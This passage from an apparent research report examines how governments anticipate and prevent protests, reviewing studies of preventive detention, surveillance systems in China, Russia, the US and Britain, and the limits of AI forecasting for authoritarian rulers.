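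In the table, a false alarm only wastes money. That is reasonable for economic support, which may do some good even where no war was coming, but not for curfews or arrests. Suppose each dollar spent on a false alarm also did $3 worth of harm to the people affected. The average return per dollar would be 52*p* − 3(1 − *p*), and at a precision of 5% it would fall from a gain of $2.60 to a loss of $0.25. The calculation also assumes that arrests prevent conflict as well as economic support does, which is generous. The case for acting on weak forecasts therefore applies only to actions that do little harm when the forecast is wrong.

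### South Africa's state insurer

Insurance is one use where a wrong forecast may do little harm. The state-owned South African Special Risks Insurance Association (SASRIA) covers losses that ordinary insurers exclude, including damage from civil unrest. The riots and looting of July 2021 cost it more than 30 billion rand in claims. *AI helps SASRIA forecast national risks* (Malinga, 2026) reports that SASRIA is now working with the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research body, to forecast destructive events.

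The system searches social media and other data for signs of trouble and checks them against one another. Muzi Dladla, a SASRIA executive, said this can help the insurer understand what may be developing weeks ahead, though it cannot necessarily predict exactly when people will destroy property. Christopher Mahlathi, an engineer at the research council, said that researchers have used the underlying techniques for years and that AI lets them build models faster and analyse more data. The models do not recommend a response, so SASRIA's staff must interpret the results and decide what to do.

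An insurer could use such forecasts to set aside reserves or to advise shopkeepers to protect their stock. It can do both with a forecast for each place, without knowing who is organising a march. But damage is harder to forecast than protest, because most protests destroy nothing. Suppose that four in five of SASRIA's protest warnings were correct and that one protest in 20 caused insured damage. Only 4% of the warnings would then be followed by an insured loss. That might help an insurer plan its reserves across the country, but it would be a poor reason to treat any particular march as a threat.

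Malinga's article gives no accuracy figures. On safeguards, Dladla mentioned human judgement and the risk of bias in AI systems, and acknowledged that South Africa's constitution protects protest. The article mentions no limits on how long SASRIA keeps people's posts or on sharing its forecasts with the police. It paraphrases Dladla as saying social media analysis can "pre-empt" a major protest. He may have meant only that SASRIA could see one coming, but a police force with the same forecast could try to stop the protest.

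## Observational studies of repression before protests begin

It is hard to measure how often governments stop protests in advance, because a database of protests doesn't record those that never happened. Such a database would include the Harare shootings of August 2018 but not the march that failed to take place in March 2011. Counting arrests of organisers doesn't solve the problem, because opponents who expect to be caught may never plan a protest.

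Governments can also disguise the arrests they do make. *Disguised Repression*, by Pan, Xu and Xu, examines why authoritarian governments charge political opponents with nonpolitical crimes. In its survey experiment, such charges lowered people's opinion of a dissident's morals, made them less willing to act on the dissident's behalf and increased their support for repression. A researcher who counts only political charges would miss these cases. Records are also getting scarcer. The Dui Hua Foundation, which had tracked Chinese political prisoners since 2000, stopped updating its *Political Prisoner Database* at the end of 2025.

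### Detentions before sensitive dates

Some dates are natural occasions for protest because people know that others are thinking of them too. In China the best known is 4 June, the anniversary of the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Truex (2019), in *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression*, calls the full set of such dates the "dissident calendar". He argues that the government, which also knows these dates, detains people to prevent protest around them.

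Truex examined detentions of Chinese dissidents from 1998 to 2014 and attributed more than 20% of them solely to politically sensitive events such as anniversaries. These detentions tended to be shorter and to rely less on formal criminal procedure, a pattern he calls "catch-and-release". This supports his explanation that the government mainly wanted to keep these dissidents out of the way during the events, since it could release them afterwards. If it had mainly wanted to punish them, it could have put them on trial at any time of year.

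*China Travel Magazine* (2025), a report by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders in the form of a mock travel magazine, describes how Chinese authorities send activists and petitioners on "forced travel" before major political events and anniversaries. The authorities often take the same long-established scholars, lawyers and journalists each time. If detention records leave out these trips, they understate how much preventive repression is timed to these dates.

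The timing of a detention does not always show whether it was preventive. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Enforcing Amnesia, China Detained and Intimidated Activists Around 31st Anniversary of Tiananmen* describes how police took Chen Siming, an activist from Hunan, on forced travel before 4 June 2020 and released him on the morning of 5 June. Hours later he published an essay and photos commemorating the anniversary, and police put him in administrative detention for 15 days. The trip was preventive, but the detention was punishment for what he published. Both would add to a peak in early June, so Truex's 20% may include some punishment. However, detentions start to rise several days before a sensitive date, when there is usually less to punish.

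Truex measured detentions but not any protests they prevented. Strikes and protests in China between 2006 and 2016 clustered around the anniversaries of failed pro-democracy movements, including Tiananmen and Charter 08, a manifesto for political reform. Most of the records of these events come from a labour rights group, so some of the protesters may have been workers pressing wage claims in a week when officials were nervous. Detaining well-known dissidents clearly does not stop all protest on these dates, but it may reduce it. Nobody can observe how many people would have protested if the police had left the dissidents alone.

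### An index built from advance warnings

Detention records like these exist for few countries. To measure prevention worldwide, Andirin and colleagues built their index from Crisis24's security alerts. They reasoned that where a government blocks the protests it sees coming, the ones that still happen are hard to foresee. The data cover 150 countries from 2010 to 2019. In the average country, analysts had flagged about 47% of protest days in advance.

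The index gives a country a 0 for any month with a protest that an alert had flagged at least a day earlier, and a 1 for any other month. The reasoning is that if a private firm knew about a protest, the government almost certainly did too, and it let the protest go ahead. A 0 is therefore fairly good evidence that the government was not blocking every protest it could foresee. A 1 is much weaker evidence of repression. The government may have blocked protests or frightened people out of planning them, or perhaps nobody wanted to protest that month.

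In the average country, a protest that analysts had flagged took place in only 32% of months, so the country scores a 1 in the other 68%. The average government cannot plausibly have been blocking protest in all of those months, so Andirin and colleagues treat the index as an upper bound on prevention. Their statistical tests rely on changes within a country, which are more informative than comparisons between a restless country and a quiet one.

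The index also depends on how many protests Crisis24 notices. If the firm misses a protest that organisers had announced, the government can look more repressive than it was. For natural disasters, which are easier to verify, Crisis24 issued an alert in 89% of the country-months with the most severe events, compared with 38% for a similar US government database. It does less well on protests. Its alerts included only 24% of the protests on an expert's list for large Iranian cities, though 89% of the protests in the alerts were on that list.

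Known crackdowns test the index more directly. Bahrain declared martial law in March 2011 to end an uprising and lifted it in June. The index rose during those months even though protests and clashes continued, so it was not simply measuring an absence of protest. In Thailand, the army took power in May 2014, and martial law formally ended in April 2015. The index still showed prevention in many later months, which fits reports from the time that similar restrictions remained in place.

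Andirin and colleagues then combined seven such episodes. The index rose by an average of 0.37 in the six months after repression increased in practice, but by only 0.15 after a formal declaration of martial law or a state of emergency. When they assigned the episodes to random countries and dates, 97.5% of the resulting averages were below about 0.17. The 0.15 could therefore be due to chance, but the 0.37 almost certainly is not. However, the larger figure depends on dates that the researchers chose themselves after reading accounts of what happened in each country.

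They also tried to improve the index by training forecasting models on the alerts, search queries, news coverage and social media posts, then using the predictions to judge which protests a government could have foreseen. The resulting indices were almost the same as the simple one, because most of the predictive information was already in the alerts. This suggests that forecasting models based on public data would add little to what analysts learn by reading announcements. But these models were built before current AI assistants, and without data from informers or private messages.

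### Sanctions and commodity prices

A government may face a weaker international response for preventing a protest than for suppressing one. The United States imposed sanctions after Cuban security forces violently suppressed protests in July 2021. It imposed none after security agents and government supporters confined dissidents to their homes that November to prevent another protest.

Andirin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 119 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The table compares months with prevention or suppression to months with protest but neither form of repression. It shows the percentage difference in how common each response was. For sanctions, it shows the difference in the following month.

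| International response | Prevention | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis24 protest alerts that mention human rights | +86% | +57% |
| Human Rights Watch alerts on police deployments, censorship, torture and similar concerns | +34% | +10% |
| Human Rights Watch alerts on force or arrests at protests | −99% | +154% |
| New sanctions over human rights or democracy | −33% | +79% |

Outsiders notice preventive repression, since human rights concerns appear more often in months when it occurs. But only suppression predicted new sanctions. In months with protest but neither kind of repression, the chance of new sanctions over human rights or democracy was about 0.65%. It was roughly 1.2% after a month with suppression. The estimate for preventive repression was negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

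Andirin and colleagues find a link between suppression and sanctions in the following month but no such link for prevention. They acknowledge, however, that they cannot rule out that the two have the same effect. The index may partly explain the difference in results, since many of the months it marks as preventive were probably just quiet and gave other countries no reason to impose sanctions.

The evidence on government revenue is stronger. A government with more revenue can pay for more police and has more to lose if it falls. But repression can also affect revenue, so a simple correlation would not show which causes which. Andirin and colleagues therefore used world prices for the commodities each country exports, which most governments cannot influence. A rise of about 10% in a country's export prices raised the index by 4.5 percentage points (plausible range 1.4 to 7.7), meaning that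 four or five more months in every 100 would pass without a protest that analysts had expected. Suppression showed no similar increase, and the estimates for it were often negative and generally too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The increase in prevention seems to be real. Higher export prices might also raise the index without any repression, by making citizens better off and less inclined to protest, but two results count against this explanation. In the annual data, export prices raised government revenue immediately but national income only after a delay. When the researchers held the frequency of protest constant, the effect of a 10% increase in revenue from commodities fell from about 4.7 points to 3.4 but remained statistically significant. The study cannot show what the governments bought.

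### Secret police and protest in dictatorships

The prevention index shows when governments try to stop foreseeable protest, but it is a poor measure of whether they succeed because it is partly defined by which protests take place. *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) compares protest in dictatorships with and without a secret police force. It counts an agency as secret police only if the agency targeted political opponents, answered directly to the leader, kept its members and operations secret, specialised in political intelligence, and used violent methods such as torture or indefinite detention. The study covers 111 non-democratic countries from 1962 to 2010 and measures protest on a scale that combines eight databases.

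Having a secret police force lowered protest by 0.27 on that scale, after accounting for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. The units have no everyday meaning, but Choulis and colleagues point out that the drop is larger than South Africa's after its first multiparty elections in 1994. The estimate became less precise when they compared only years under the same regime, so part of the evidence comes from changes of regime, when much else changes besides the police.

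Studies of single countries have found the opposite. Choulis and colleagues cite research finding that communities in communist Poland were more likely to protest if they were exposed to secret police officers, and that political imprisonment in East Germany led to more protest. These findings are compatible with theirs if secret police reduce protest across a country but provoke anger where they are most active. Alternatively, the effect may vary from one dictatorship to another, which an average over 111 countries would hide.

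Choulis and colleagues argue that secret police reduce protest by gathering information about dissidents and by frightening everyone else. They cannot separate these two effects in their data, because the agencies that run informers also torture prisoners. An AI forecast would give the police information but would not frighten people, at least until they learned that the police were using it. The 0.27 is therefore a poor guide to how much forecasting alone would reduce protest.

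### Facial recognition in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) links 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 to government contracts with companies that make facial-recognition software. The contracts date from 2013 to 2019, so the study covers what police bought before language models were in wide use.

Local unrest led to more purchases of facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, its police and other security agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more of the technology in the next quarter. Based on the study's summary figures, roughly 18 extra reports of unrest were followed by 0.7 extra contracts, when the average was 1.7 a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so officials were mostly responding to unrest that had already happened.

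A booming city might have both more unrest and more money for technology, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, Beraja and colleagues also made an estimate using only the unrest that could be predicted from local weather, such as thunder and rain, on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. The same agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Those that acquired more facial recognition later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

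The researchers then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Weather that usually brings unrest had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more facial recognition. The researchers used weather because the places that bought the most technology also had the most unrest, so simply comparing unrest between places would have been misleading. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from police use of the technology rather than local wealth or modernity.

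The measure of unrest is a weak point. The data come from GDELT, an automated database of news reports, and only about a quarter of the reports were of protests. The rest were of demands and threats. Andirin and colleagues checked several global sources against an expert's list of protests in China over two years and found none of the listed protests in GDELT. Beraja and colleagues checked their data against other counts, including one from Radio Free Asia, and found very similar levels of unrest. Officials may also respond more to events that reach the news than to those that don't. Still, the data may be a better measure of how tense a prefecture was than of how many protests it had.

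*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, uses much more detailed data on protest. It combines records of 136,330 protests in China with the locations of surveillance cameras, which software identified in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras without facial recognition had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city. But they reduced protest within about 200 metres in the most heavily monitored places, though some protests may have moved a street or two away.

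The paper's explanation is that people avoid protesting in front of a camera, and that facial recognition lets police identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows. The city-level result is an association, so something else about those cities could explain it. But Beraja and colleagues found that police buy more facial recognition after unrest, so the cities with the most of it should tend to have more protest. They have less, which makes it more likely that the technology reduces protest.

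Both studies concern facial recognition, which identifies people but does not predict when or where a protest will happen. Its effects are therefore better evidence about surveillance of individuals than about forecasts for places. None of the studies in this section compared what happened when officials received a forecast with what happened when they did not. To do that, researchers would need to know which police forces received forecasts and when, and police forces have little reason to tell them. Detaining an organiser in advance does not show that police used an algorithm, because they may have relied on an informer or a diary instead.

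### Would a calendar be enough?

Repressive governments can anticipate protests without AI when they fall on fixed dates, such as the Tiananmen anniversary on 4 June, or when organisers have published the time and place of a march. For these events, a developer that refuses to help with forecasts protects nobody, which is an objection to restricting AI forecasts of protest.

But sensitive dates explain only a minority of the detentions Truex studied, even if his estimate is somewhat low. The rest show that police also had reason to detain dissidents at other times of year. Their number does not measure how much forecasting could add, because many were probably punishment for things people had already done.

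Some of the most serious protests also have no date known in advance. The White Paper protests of November 2022, in which people held up blank sheets of paper, followed a deadly apartment fire in Urumqi, in western China, that no calendar could have listed and no AI assistant could have predicted. According to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China's 'White Paper' Protests* (2025), more than 100 people are known to have been arrested that month.

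Freedom House, a US research and advocacy group, recorded 216 protests in 2022 against China's strict Covid-19 controls. The protests became more frequent over several months and peaked in late November. A week later, the government effectively dropped the policy. An AI assistant might have noticed the growing anger by following scattered local reports, which it could do cheaply. A calendar would not have shown this trend. An earlier warning might have led the government to give way sooner, or to arrest more people before the peak.

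Chinese police seem to want to predict unrest from more than known dates. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that local authorities are adding language models and computer vision to millions of old cameras, partly to predict unrest. The purchases show that the authorities expect some benefit, but they are not evidence that the systems work.

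Knowing when protests are likely is also of little use to police who don't know whom to detain. China's police can take the same people away before every anniversary because they have spent years identifying them. Liu (2022) argues in *Dissent Networks, State Repression, and Strategic Clemency for Defection* that few states have this much information and that most dictators struggle to get it. He studied Taiwan under authoritarian rule between 1949 and 1991, when the government was often unsure whether it had caught everyone who mattered. It tended to execute dissident leaders, recruiters and people closely connected to them, and it was more lenient with defectors who brought information.

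On Liu's account, better information could spare some people on the edges of a movement while making the movement itself easier to destroy. A government could work out without an assistant that an anniversary or a fuel price rise might bring people into the streets. It would gain more from an assistant that could identify the organisers by searching posts, photographs and news reports.

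## Documented state systems for anticipating protest

Governments rarely publish how they anticipate protest. Most of what outsiders know comes from detainees, court records, procurement papers, leaked files and patents. When many detainees describe the same treatment and court records match their accounts, the state is almost certainly using the system in question. Procurement papers show that an agency wanted or bought a system, but not that it works. Leaked company files show what engineers were working on, and a patent may show only that someone thought of a system.

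Many of these systems don't forecast anything. A camera that recognises a known activist at a ticket gate is a monitoring tool, even if police use it to stop a protest before it starts. The table shows how the main cases rate on both points.

| Case | Best evidence | Is the system in use? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang policing platform, China | Interviews, procurement notices, officials' own posts | Yes, by 2017 | Flags individuals as potential threats |
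| Moscow metro cameras, Russia | Interviews, court records | Yes | Recognises people on a watchlist |
| Police Cloud, China | Tender documents, local press | In part | Mostly tracks people |
| Petitioner scoring in Tianjin, China | Procurement papers | Police bought it; use unclear | Forecasts whether a person will travel to Beijing to complain |
| Geedge Networks, China | Leaked research notes | No evidence that the predictive part is | Aims to forecast individuals' behaviour |
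| Chinese patents of 2025 | Patent filings | Unknown | Some forecast, some detect crowds |
| Social media monitoring, United States | Contract, call for bids | Agencies have bought tools | Monitors posts |
| Internet intelligence unit, Britain | Press reports | Yes | Monitors posts for early signs of unrest |

### Xinjiang: lists of people to investigate

The best evidence that a state has acted on predictions about individuals comes from Xinjiang, a region in north-western China that is home to 11 million Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (Human Rights Watch, 2018) describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones, bank and health records and officials' visits to people's homes. A businessman in Urumqi, the regional capital, showed Human Rights Watch a form he had to fill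 in for the platform in 2017. The form asked how often he prayed and whether he or his relatives had any involvement in political instability.

The platform sends officials the names of people it has flagged. Officials are supposed to follow up the same day, often with a visit, and to weigh the result against other information about the person. Two people told Human Rights Watch that they had seen the platform's computers generate lists of people for the police to round up. One had heard police say that some of those listed would go to detention or to "political education centers", where the authorities hold people indefinitely without charge or trial. An official post on the messaging service WeChat confirms part of this account, describing how the authorities used the platform to analyse local officials they suspected of disloyalty, then sent them to such a centre.

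Human Rights Watch estimated that the authorities had sent tens of thousands of people to the centres since about April 2016, but nobody outside the government knows how many of them the platform had flagged. Its accuracy is also unknown. One team of local officials reported that the platform had flagged villagers who let their phone service lapse for no apparent reason. A police researcher who worked on a similar system said officers would visit someone who usually bought 5 kg of fertiliser and suddenly bought 15 kg. Rules like these find unusual behaviour, which for most people probably has an innocent explanation. The police have publicised two successes against ordinary crime, one involving a petty thief and the other an unlawful financial transaction.

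The platform forecasts whether individuals will be disloyal or violent in general, rather than whether they will protest on a particular day. It is still relevant to protest because the authorities' campaign treated peaceful political and religious expression as a security threat. The platform predates today's language models, and the authorities detained people on this scale without an AI assistant, although one could read far more of the notes that officials write after home visits.

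### The Police Cloud and Tianjin's petitioners

Outside Xinjiang, the evidence consists mainly of purchasing documents. Human Rights Watch's *China: Police 'Big Data' Systems Violate Privacy, Target Dissent* (2017) analyses tenders that police in Shandong, Jiangsu and Tianjin issued for a project called the Police Cloud. The city of Weihai planned to combine 63 types of police data with 115 types from 43 other government departments and industries. One purpose was to watch "focus personnel", a police category that includes terrorists, major criminals and people who "undermine stability". It also includes petitioners, who take complaints to higher authorities, usually about abuses by local officials.

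A Shandong newspaper illustrated the system with an example much simpler than the predictions described in the tenders. In September 2015, police received an automatic alert that a man with a record of drug use had checked into a hotel. They visited him, discovered that the state had punished his sister for "endangering state security", and put him under special monitoring. The alert apparently came from comparing a hotel register with a list of names. Although it involved no prediction, it led police to treat the man as a political risk because of his sister.

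Human Rights Watch also found reasons to doubt that the Police Cloud worked as planned. Other agencies resisted sharing their data, frontline officers collected incomplete information, and few knew how to analyse it. Two experts who reviewed the findings doubted that police had enough data to follow large numbers of people in real time.

Tianjin's police later bought software that comes closer to forecasting protest. *'An Invisible Cage'* (2022), a New York Times investigation that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted, describes a product from the camera maker Hikvision that scores petitioners on how likely they are to travel to Beijing. Local officials want to prevent these trips because petitioners can embarrass them or expose wrongdoing, and the central government doesn't want aggrieved people gathering in the capital. The score depends on a person's relationships, past trips and circumstances.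 The procurement document calls for a higher risk level for anyone who has low social status or has suffered a major tragedy. Many people petition because officials mishandled a tragedy such as a fatal accident, so the event that led someone to petition can also raise their risk level.

The document also mentions plans to use the data to train machine-learning models, which suggests that the first version followed rules written by people. It is good evidence of what the police bought and why, but no figures have been published on how often the scores were right. The New York Times calls the technologies it investigated "largely unproven". Its reporters found that predictive software was less common than software built around lists of people whom police already distrusted. In more than 100 procurement documents, the targets were "key persons" such as petitioners, political agitators and people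 with mental illness. One product let police set an alarm for when four people with a history of protest entered the same park. This is monitoring rather than forecasting, though it might give officers time to break up a small gathering.

Sales material is weaker evidence than these purchases. In internal presentations, Megvii, another surveillance company, promised to "dig out ordinary people who seem innocent". Megvii told the newspaper that it was concerned with safety and convenience, not with monitoring any particular group.

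A more recent discovery also mostly concerns tracking. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) reports that a researcher found an unsecured demonstration version of a system for police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. It held real data on almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021, and it could alert police when a journalist they had tagged entered their area. The real data make this stronger evidence than a patent, but a demonstration version cannot show how officers responded to the alerts.

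### What the patents of 2025 propose

In a 2026 review for the China Media Project, the researcher Alex Colville describes a series of Chinese patents for using AI to anticipate unrest. In one, from December 2025, the Fujian Police Academy proposed a detector of "potential mass incidents", the official euphemism for protests, riots and strikes. It would use cameras, sound sensors and official reports to detect an abnormal build-up of people. Because a crowd has to start forming before the system can detect it, police would get very little warning. The system might help them disperse a protest early, but it would not help them identify people to detain the day before.

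Guizhou Normal University's August 2025 patent proposes using OpenAI's GPT models as the "core reasoning tool" in a system that would predict "social governance incidents" from reports about individuals, including their personality, emotional state and exposure to "negative cultural influences". Social governance is a broad official term that covers the management of unrest. The patent does not explain how to measure negative cultural influences. One danger of using a language model for this purpose is that it would probably return a confident-sounding assessment anyway.

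OpenAI has barred individual users in China since 2024, but according to the China Media Project, businesses there can still use its models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Colville thinks the authorities are more likely to use Chinese models, which are improving and don't require them to send sensitive data to a foreign company. Several of the patents name models from DeepSeek, Baidu or iFlytek. A company in Shenzhen proposed using Meta's Llama to look for "negative sentiment" on social media. The proposal's stated purpose is to detect natural disasters and failing infrastructure, but the same design could monitor political unrest. So if one American developer refused to help, a well-resourced police force could still do this work, though it might be slower or worse.

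A university in Chongqing designed a system specifically to assess petitioners. It would treat them as high risk if they were homeless or had gone more than a year without steady work. Colville says it is unclear whether the authorities will fully deploy any of these inventions. The patents show that Chinese institutions consider general-purpose models suitable for this work, but the accounts that AI companies have banned are better evidence of actual attempts.

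### Geedge Networks: from research notes to headlines

Geedge Networks sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for censoring the internet. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leak in September 2025 exposed 572 GiB of documents, source code and programs from Geedge and a related laboratory. GFW Report's *Geedge & MESA Leak* lists the company's customers as governments in places such as Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian, and buyers in Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. The products include dashboards that let governments track individuals and groups in real time, according to Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*. The leak is strong evidence of censorship and monitoring.

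The evidence on prediction is weaker. It comes from *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper that draws on minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams. The teams were exploring how large language models could combine location histories, browsing records and social ties into profiles of people deemed "harmful", hoping to predict what those people would do next and with whom. The most recent files date from 2024, when the researchers were discussing a shortage of advanced chips and turning to less demanding methods.

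Benson and Goldstein acknowledge that the system's current capabilities are unclear and that it may be less accurate than its designers hope. But they also claim in their introduction that such data "can now profile individuals at scale", and notes about research in progress cannot establish that. They recommend stricter US controls on chip exports. Their account of the shortage supports that recommendation, but it also suggests that Geedge had not finished the system by 2024.

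The claims grew stronger as other outlets repeated them. NDTV, relaying a New York Times report in June 2026, described Geedge as "on the verge" of turning science fiction into reality. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Chinese AI Surveillance System Predicts Potential Dissenters*, describes the tools as already developed and classifies the case as realised harm. The Vanderbilt paper contains no evidence that anyone has used Geedge's predictions, though someone who saw only the OECD entry might conclude that they had led to arrests.

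### Moscow's metro

Moscow's police have used facial recognition, which makes no predictions, to prevent people from protesting. Cameras at the metro's gates photograph passengers, and software compares their faces with a database. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases for *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* (2023) and interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in metro stations. Most of the protesters whose arrests involved the cameras had joined demonstrations in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police also began using the cameras to stop people before they could protest.

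In May 2022, Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, stood alone in Pushkin Square with an anti-war poster. A little over a week later, police stopped him in the metro on his way to a protest and told him the system had flagged him for his political activism. They let him go after a few hours, then detained him again on his way home. An official from the police centre for combating extremism advised him not to join demonstrations because he had a young child.

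Of the 29 people Reuters interviewed, 28 understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them. Seven said police told them the aim was to stop them protesting, and at least 12 signed a promise not to protest or an acknowledgement that they had been warned. Some had not been going to a protest, including a man who was taking his wife and children to the theatre. The police charged none of the 29 with an offence, so a count of prosecutions would not include them.

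By August 2023 the human rights group OVD-Info knew of at least 595 cases in which the authorities had used facial recognition against dissenters, and it classed 141 of the detentions as preventive. Its report, *The stalker state* (2023), includes court papers that support the detainees' accounts. In one case, officers testified that an operator of the system, called Sfera (Sphere), had texted them about a woman who had just entered a station. She was on the system's list of people wanted for taking part in a rally.

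OVD-Info found that police made preventive detentions on public holidays and other days they considered dangerous, whether or not anyone had planned a protest. The forecast therefore relied on little more than a calendar and a list of earlier protesters, and police used the cameras to find the people on the list. The practice predates the war. Reuters (2021) spoke to a man who said police had detained him in the metro before a rally that January and then released him.

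In July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Nikolai Glukhin's rights to privacy and freedom of expression. Police had traced him after he travelled on the metro with a life-size cutout of a political prisoner. He was punished for something he had already done, but the court's objection that Russian law placed no real limits on facial recognition applies equally to preventive detentions. Russia refuses to comply with the ruling, so it has had little effect there. By October 2025, police were also using the technology to detain men contesting their conscription, according to a rights group cited in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025).

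A similar report from India has less published support. *The global net* (2026), a newsletter on surveillance, cites a Tech Policy Press article describing Indian police using facial recognition to arrest people on their way to protests.

### The United States and Britain

American agencies have bought tools that monitor what people post online. Zhukova (2025), in *ICE Deploys AI to Watch What You Post Online*, reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $5.7 million contract for AI software that can monitor billions of social media posts. Earlier that year, ICE had invited bids for AI that would classify posts as positive, neutral or negative, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026). The advocacy group also reports that agencies have used AI to monitor protesters' accounts. It says people of different political views have reason to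 worry, since in 2021 the US Postal Service tracked posts about protests against lockdowns on platforms popular with the right.

These sources describe monitoring, not protest forecasts. The contract is good evidence that ICE bought the software, but the call for bids shows only what ICE wanted. Classifying the mood of posts could provide data for a forecast, but these sources contain no public evidence that an agency scores Americans on how likely they are to protest. The closest report of prediction concerns a company, the AI developer Anthropic. Boguslaw (2026), in *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, uses job postings and interviews to argue that the company is trying to predict incidents involving its opponents.

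Britain's police openly aim to anticipate unrest. After riots in 2024 exposed gaps in police planning, the government set up a national team of detectives to monitor social media and flag early signs of disorder (*Elite police unit to monitor social media for anti-migrant posts*, The Independent, July 2025). The Free Speech Union's *Elite police squad reports over 100 social media posts to local forces* (2026) criticised the team's referrals as a threat to free speech. The number of referrals shows that the team is active, but not whether its warnings were right or how local police responded.

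An assessment of a planned protest can also lead to less policing. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, has published a work diary by an internet intelligence researcher. The researcher learned of a possible protest that evening, searched social media and found that the group's earlier protests had all been short and peaceful. This reduced the need for public order officers to intervene. The College presumably chose an example that reflects well on the job, but it is plausible. The researcher had to look into the group's past, but apparently did not score any individual.

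Much less is known about Britain's intelligence agencies, which work almost entirely in secret. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) concludes from leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements that their AI can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict people's movements. This inference is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the agencies forecast protest.

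### Why these systems may disappoint rulers

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI cannot give rulers the precise control that both its promoters and its critics expect. A ruler who lowers the warning threshold to miss fewer opponents also targets more harmless people, which can provoke a backlash. The paper calls this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argues that more data and better engineering won't remove it, because real threats are rare, citizens adapt, and officials have reasons to manipulate the figures.

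In a hypothetical city of a million adults, 1,000 would organise a protest, and the police can set their software to one of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Organisers flagged | Other people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 999 | 33% |
| Medium | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Low | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |

Moving from the medium threshold to the low one catches 150 more organisers but flags about 40,000 more people who would not have organised anything. If the police detain everyone flagged, the change is worthwhile for the ruler only if missing one organiser would harm him more than about 266 wrongful detentions would. A government that fears courts, elections or riots would probably not accept that trade. In Xinjiang, where people had no effective way to challenge their detention, wrongful detentions did the government much less harm. The dilemma therefore gives people less protection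 when their government has less to fear from them. A more accurate model would reduce both kinds of error, though some trade-off would remain.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between tightening control and abruptly loosening it, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's zero-Covid policy, which local officials enforced rigidly until the government suddenly relaxed it after the White Paper protests. The case shows that indiscriminate control can provoke the unrest it is meant to prevent. It is weaker evidence about predictive software, because the protesters objected to a public health policy and the government also faced economic strain.

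People hide more as repression increases, which leaves less useful information for training AI, according to the abstract of a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The argument applies Kuran's idea of preference falsification to software. One possible example is Zhang Yuqiao, a 74-year-old Chinese petitioner interviewed by The New York Times, who turns off his phones, pays in cash and buys train tickets to places he doesn't intend to visit. But hiding can itself attract attention. Zhang said that officers now come to his house whenever he switches off his phone, and the Tianjin software has a feature for petitioners who try to avoid detection.

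Even an accurate warning is useful to a regime only if its enforcers act on it, and Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that they can shirk, defect or disobey. The evidence from China is mixed. Human Rights Watch found officers careless about collecting data for the Police Cloud, but experts told the New York Times that superiors evaluate police on how they respond to automated alarms, which leaves officers little room to ignore them.

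### Can an inaccurate system still repress people?

A system that predicts badly can still frighten people. Noam Yuchtman, an economist who co-wrote the Beraja et al. study of Chinese facial recognition, told the New York Times that a system that frequently sends officers to people's doors "can work pretty well" at discouraging unrest where the police face no real accountability.

How much a system deters protest depends on what people believe about it. Suppose detention does a person 100 units of harm. If police detain half of those who protest and 1% of those who don't, protesting adds 49 units to a person's expected harm. If a useless system leads police to detain 10% of each group, protesting adds nothing, so fear of detention gives nobody a reason to stay at home. But if people wrongly believe the useless system is accurate, it deters them as much as an accurate one would. According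 to the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, one of the researchers who wrote *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls this kind of power a "panopticon bluff".

A government with a poor system therefore has reason to exaggerate what the system can do. Russia's security service, the FSB, appears to exaggerate its reach in a related way. The Moscow Times' *ФСБ стала массово снимать постановочные видео задержаний для устрашения россиян* (2026) reports that experts from a project that supports political prisoners studied 70 criminal cases with FSB videos and concluded that the agency had staged arrests and confessions on camera to suggest total control. Reporting that overstates what systems like Geedge's can do could help a government bluff by persuading people that the software already works.

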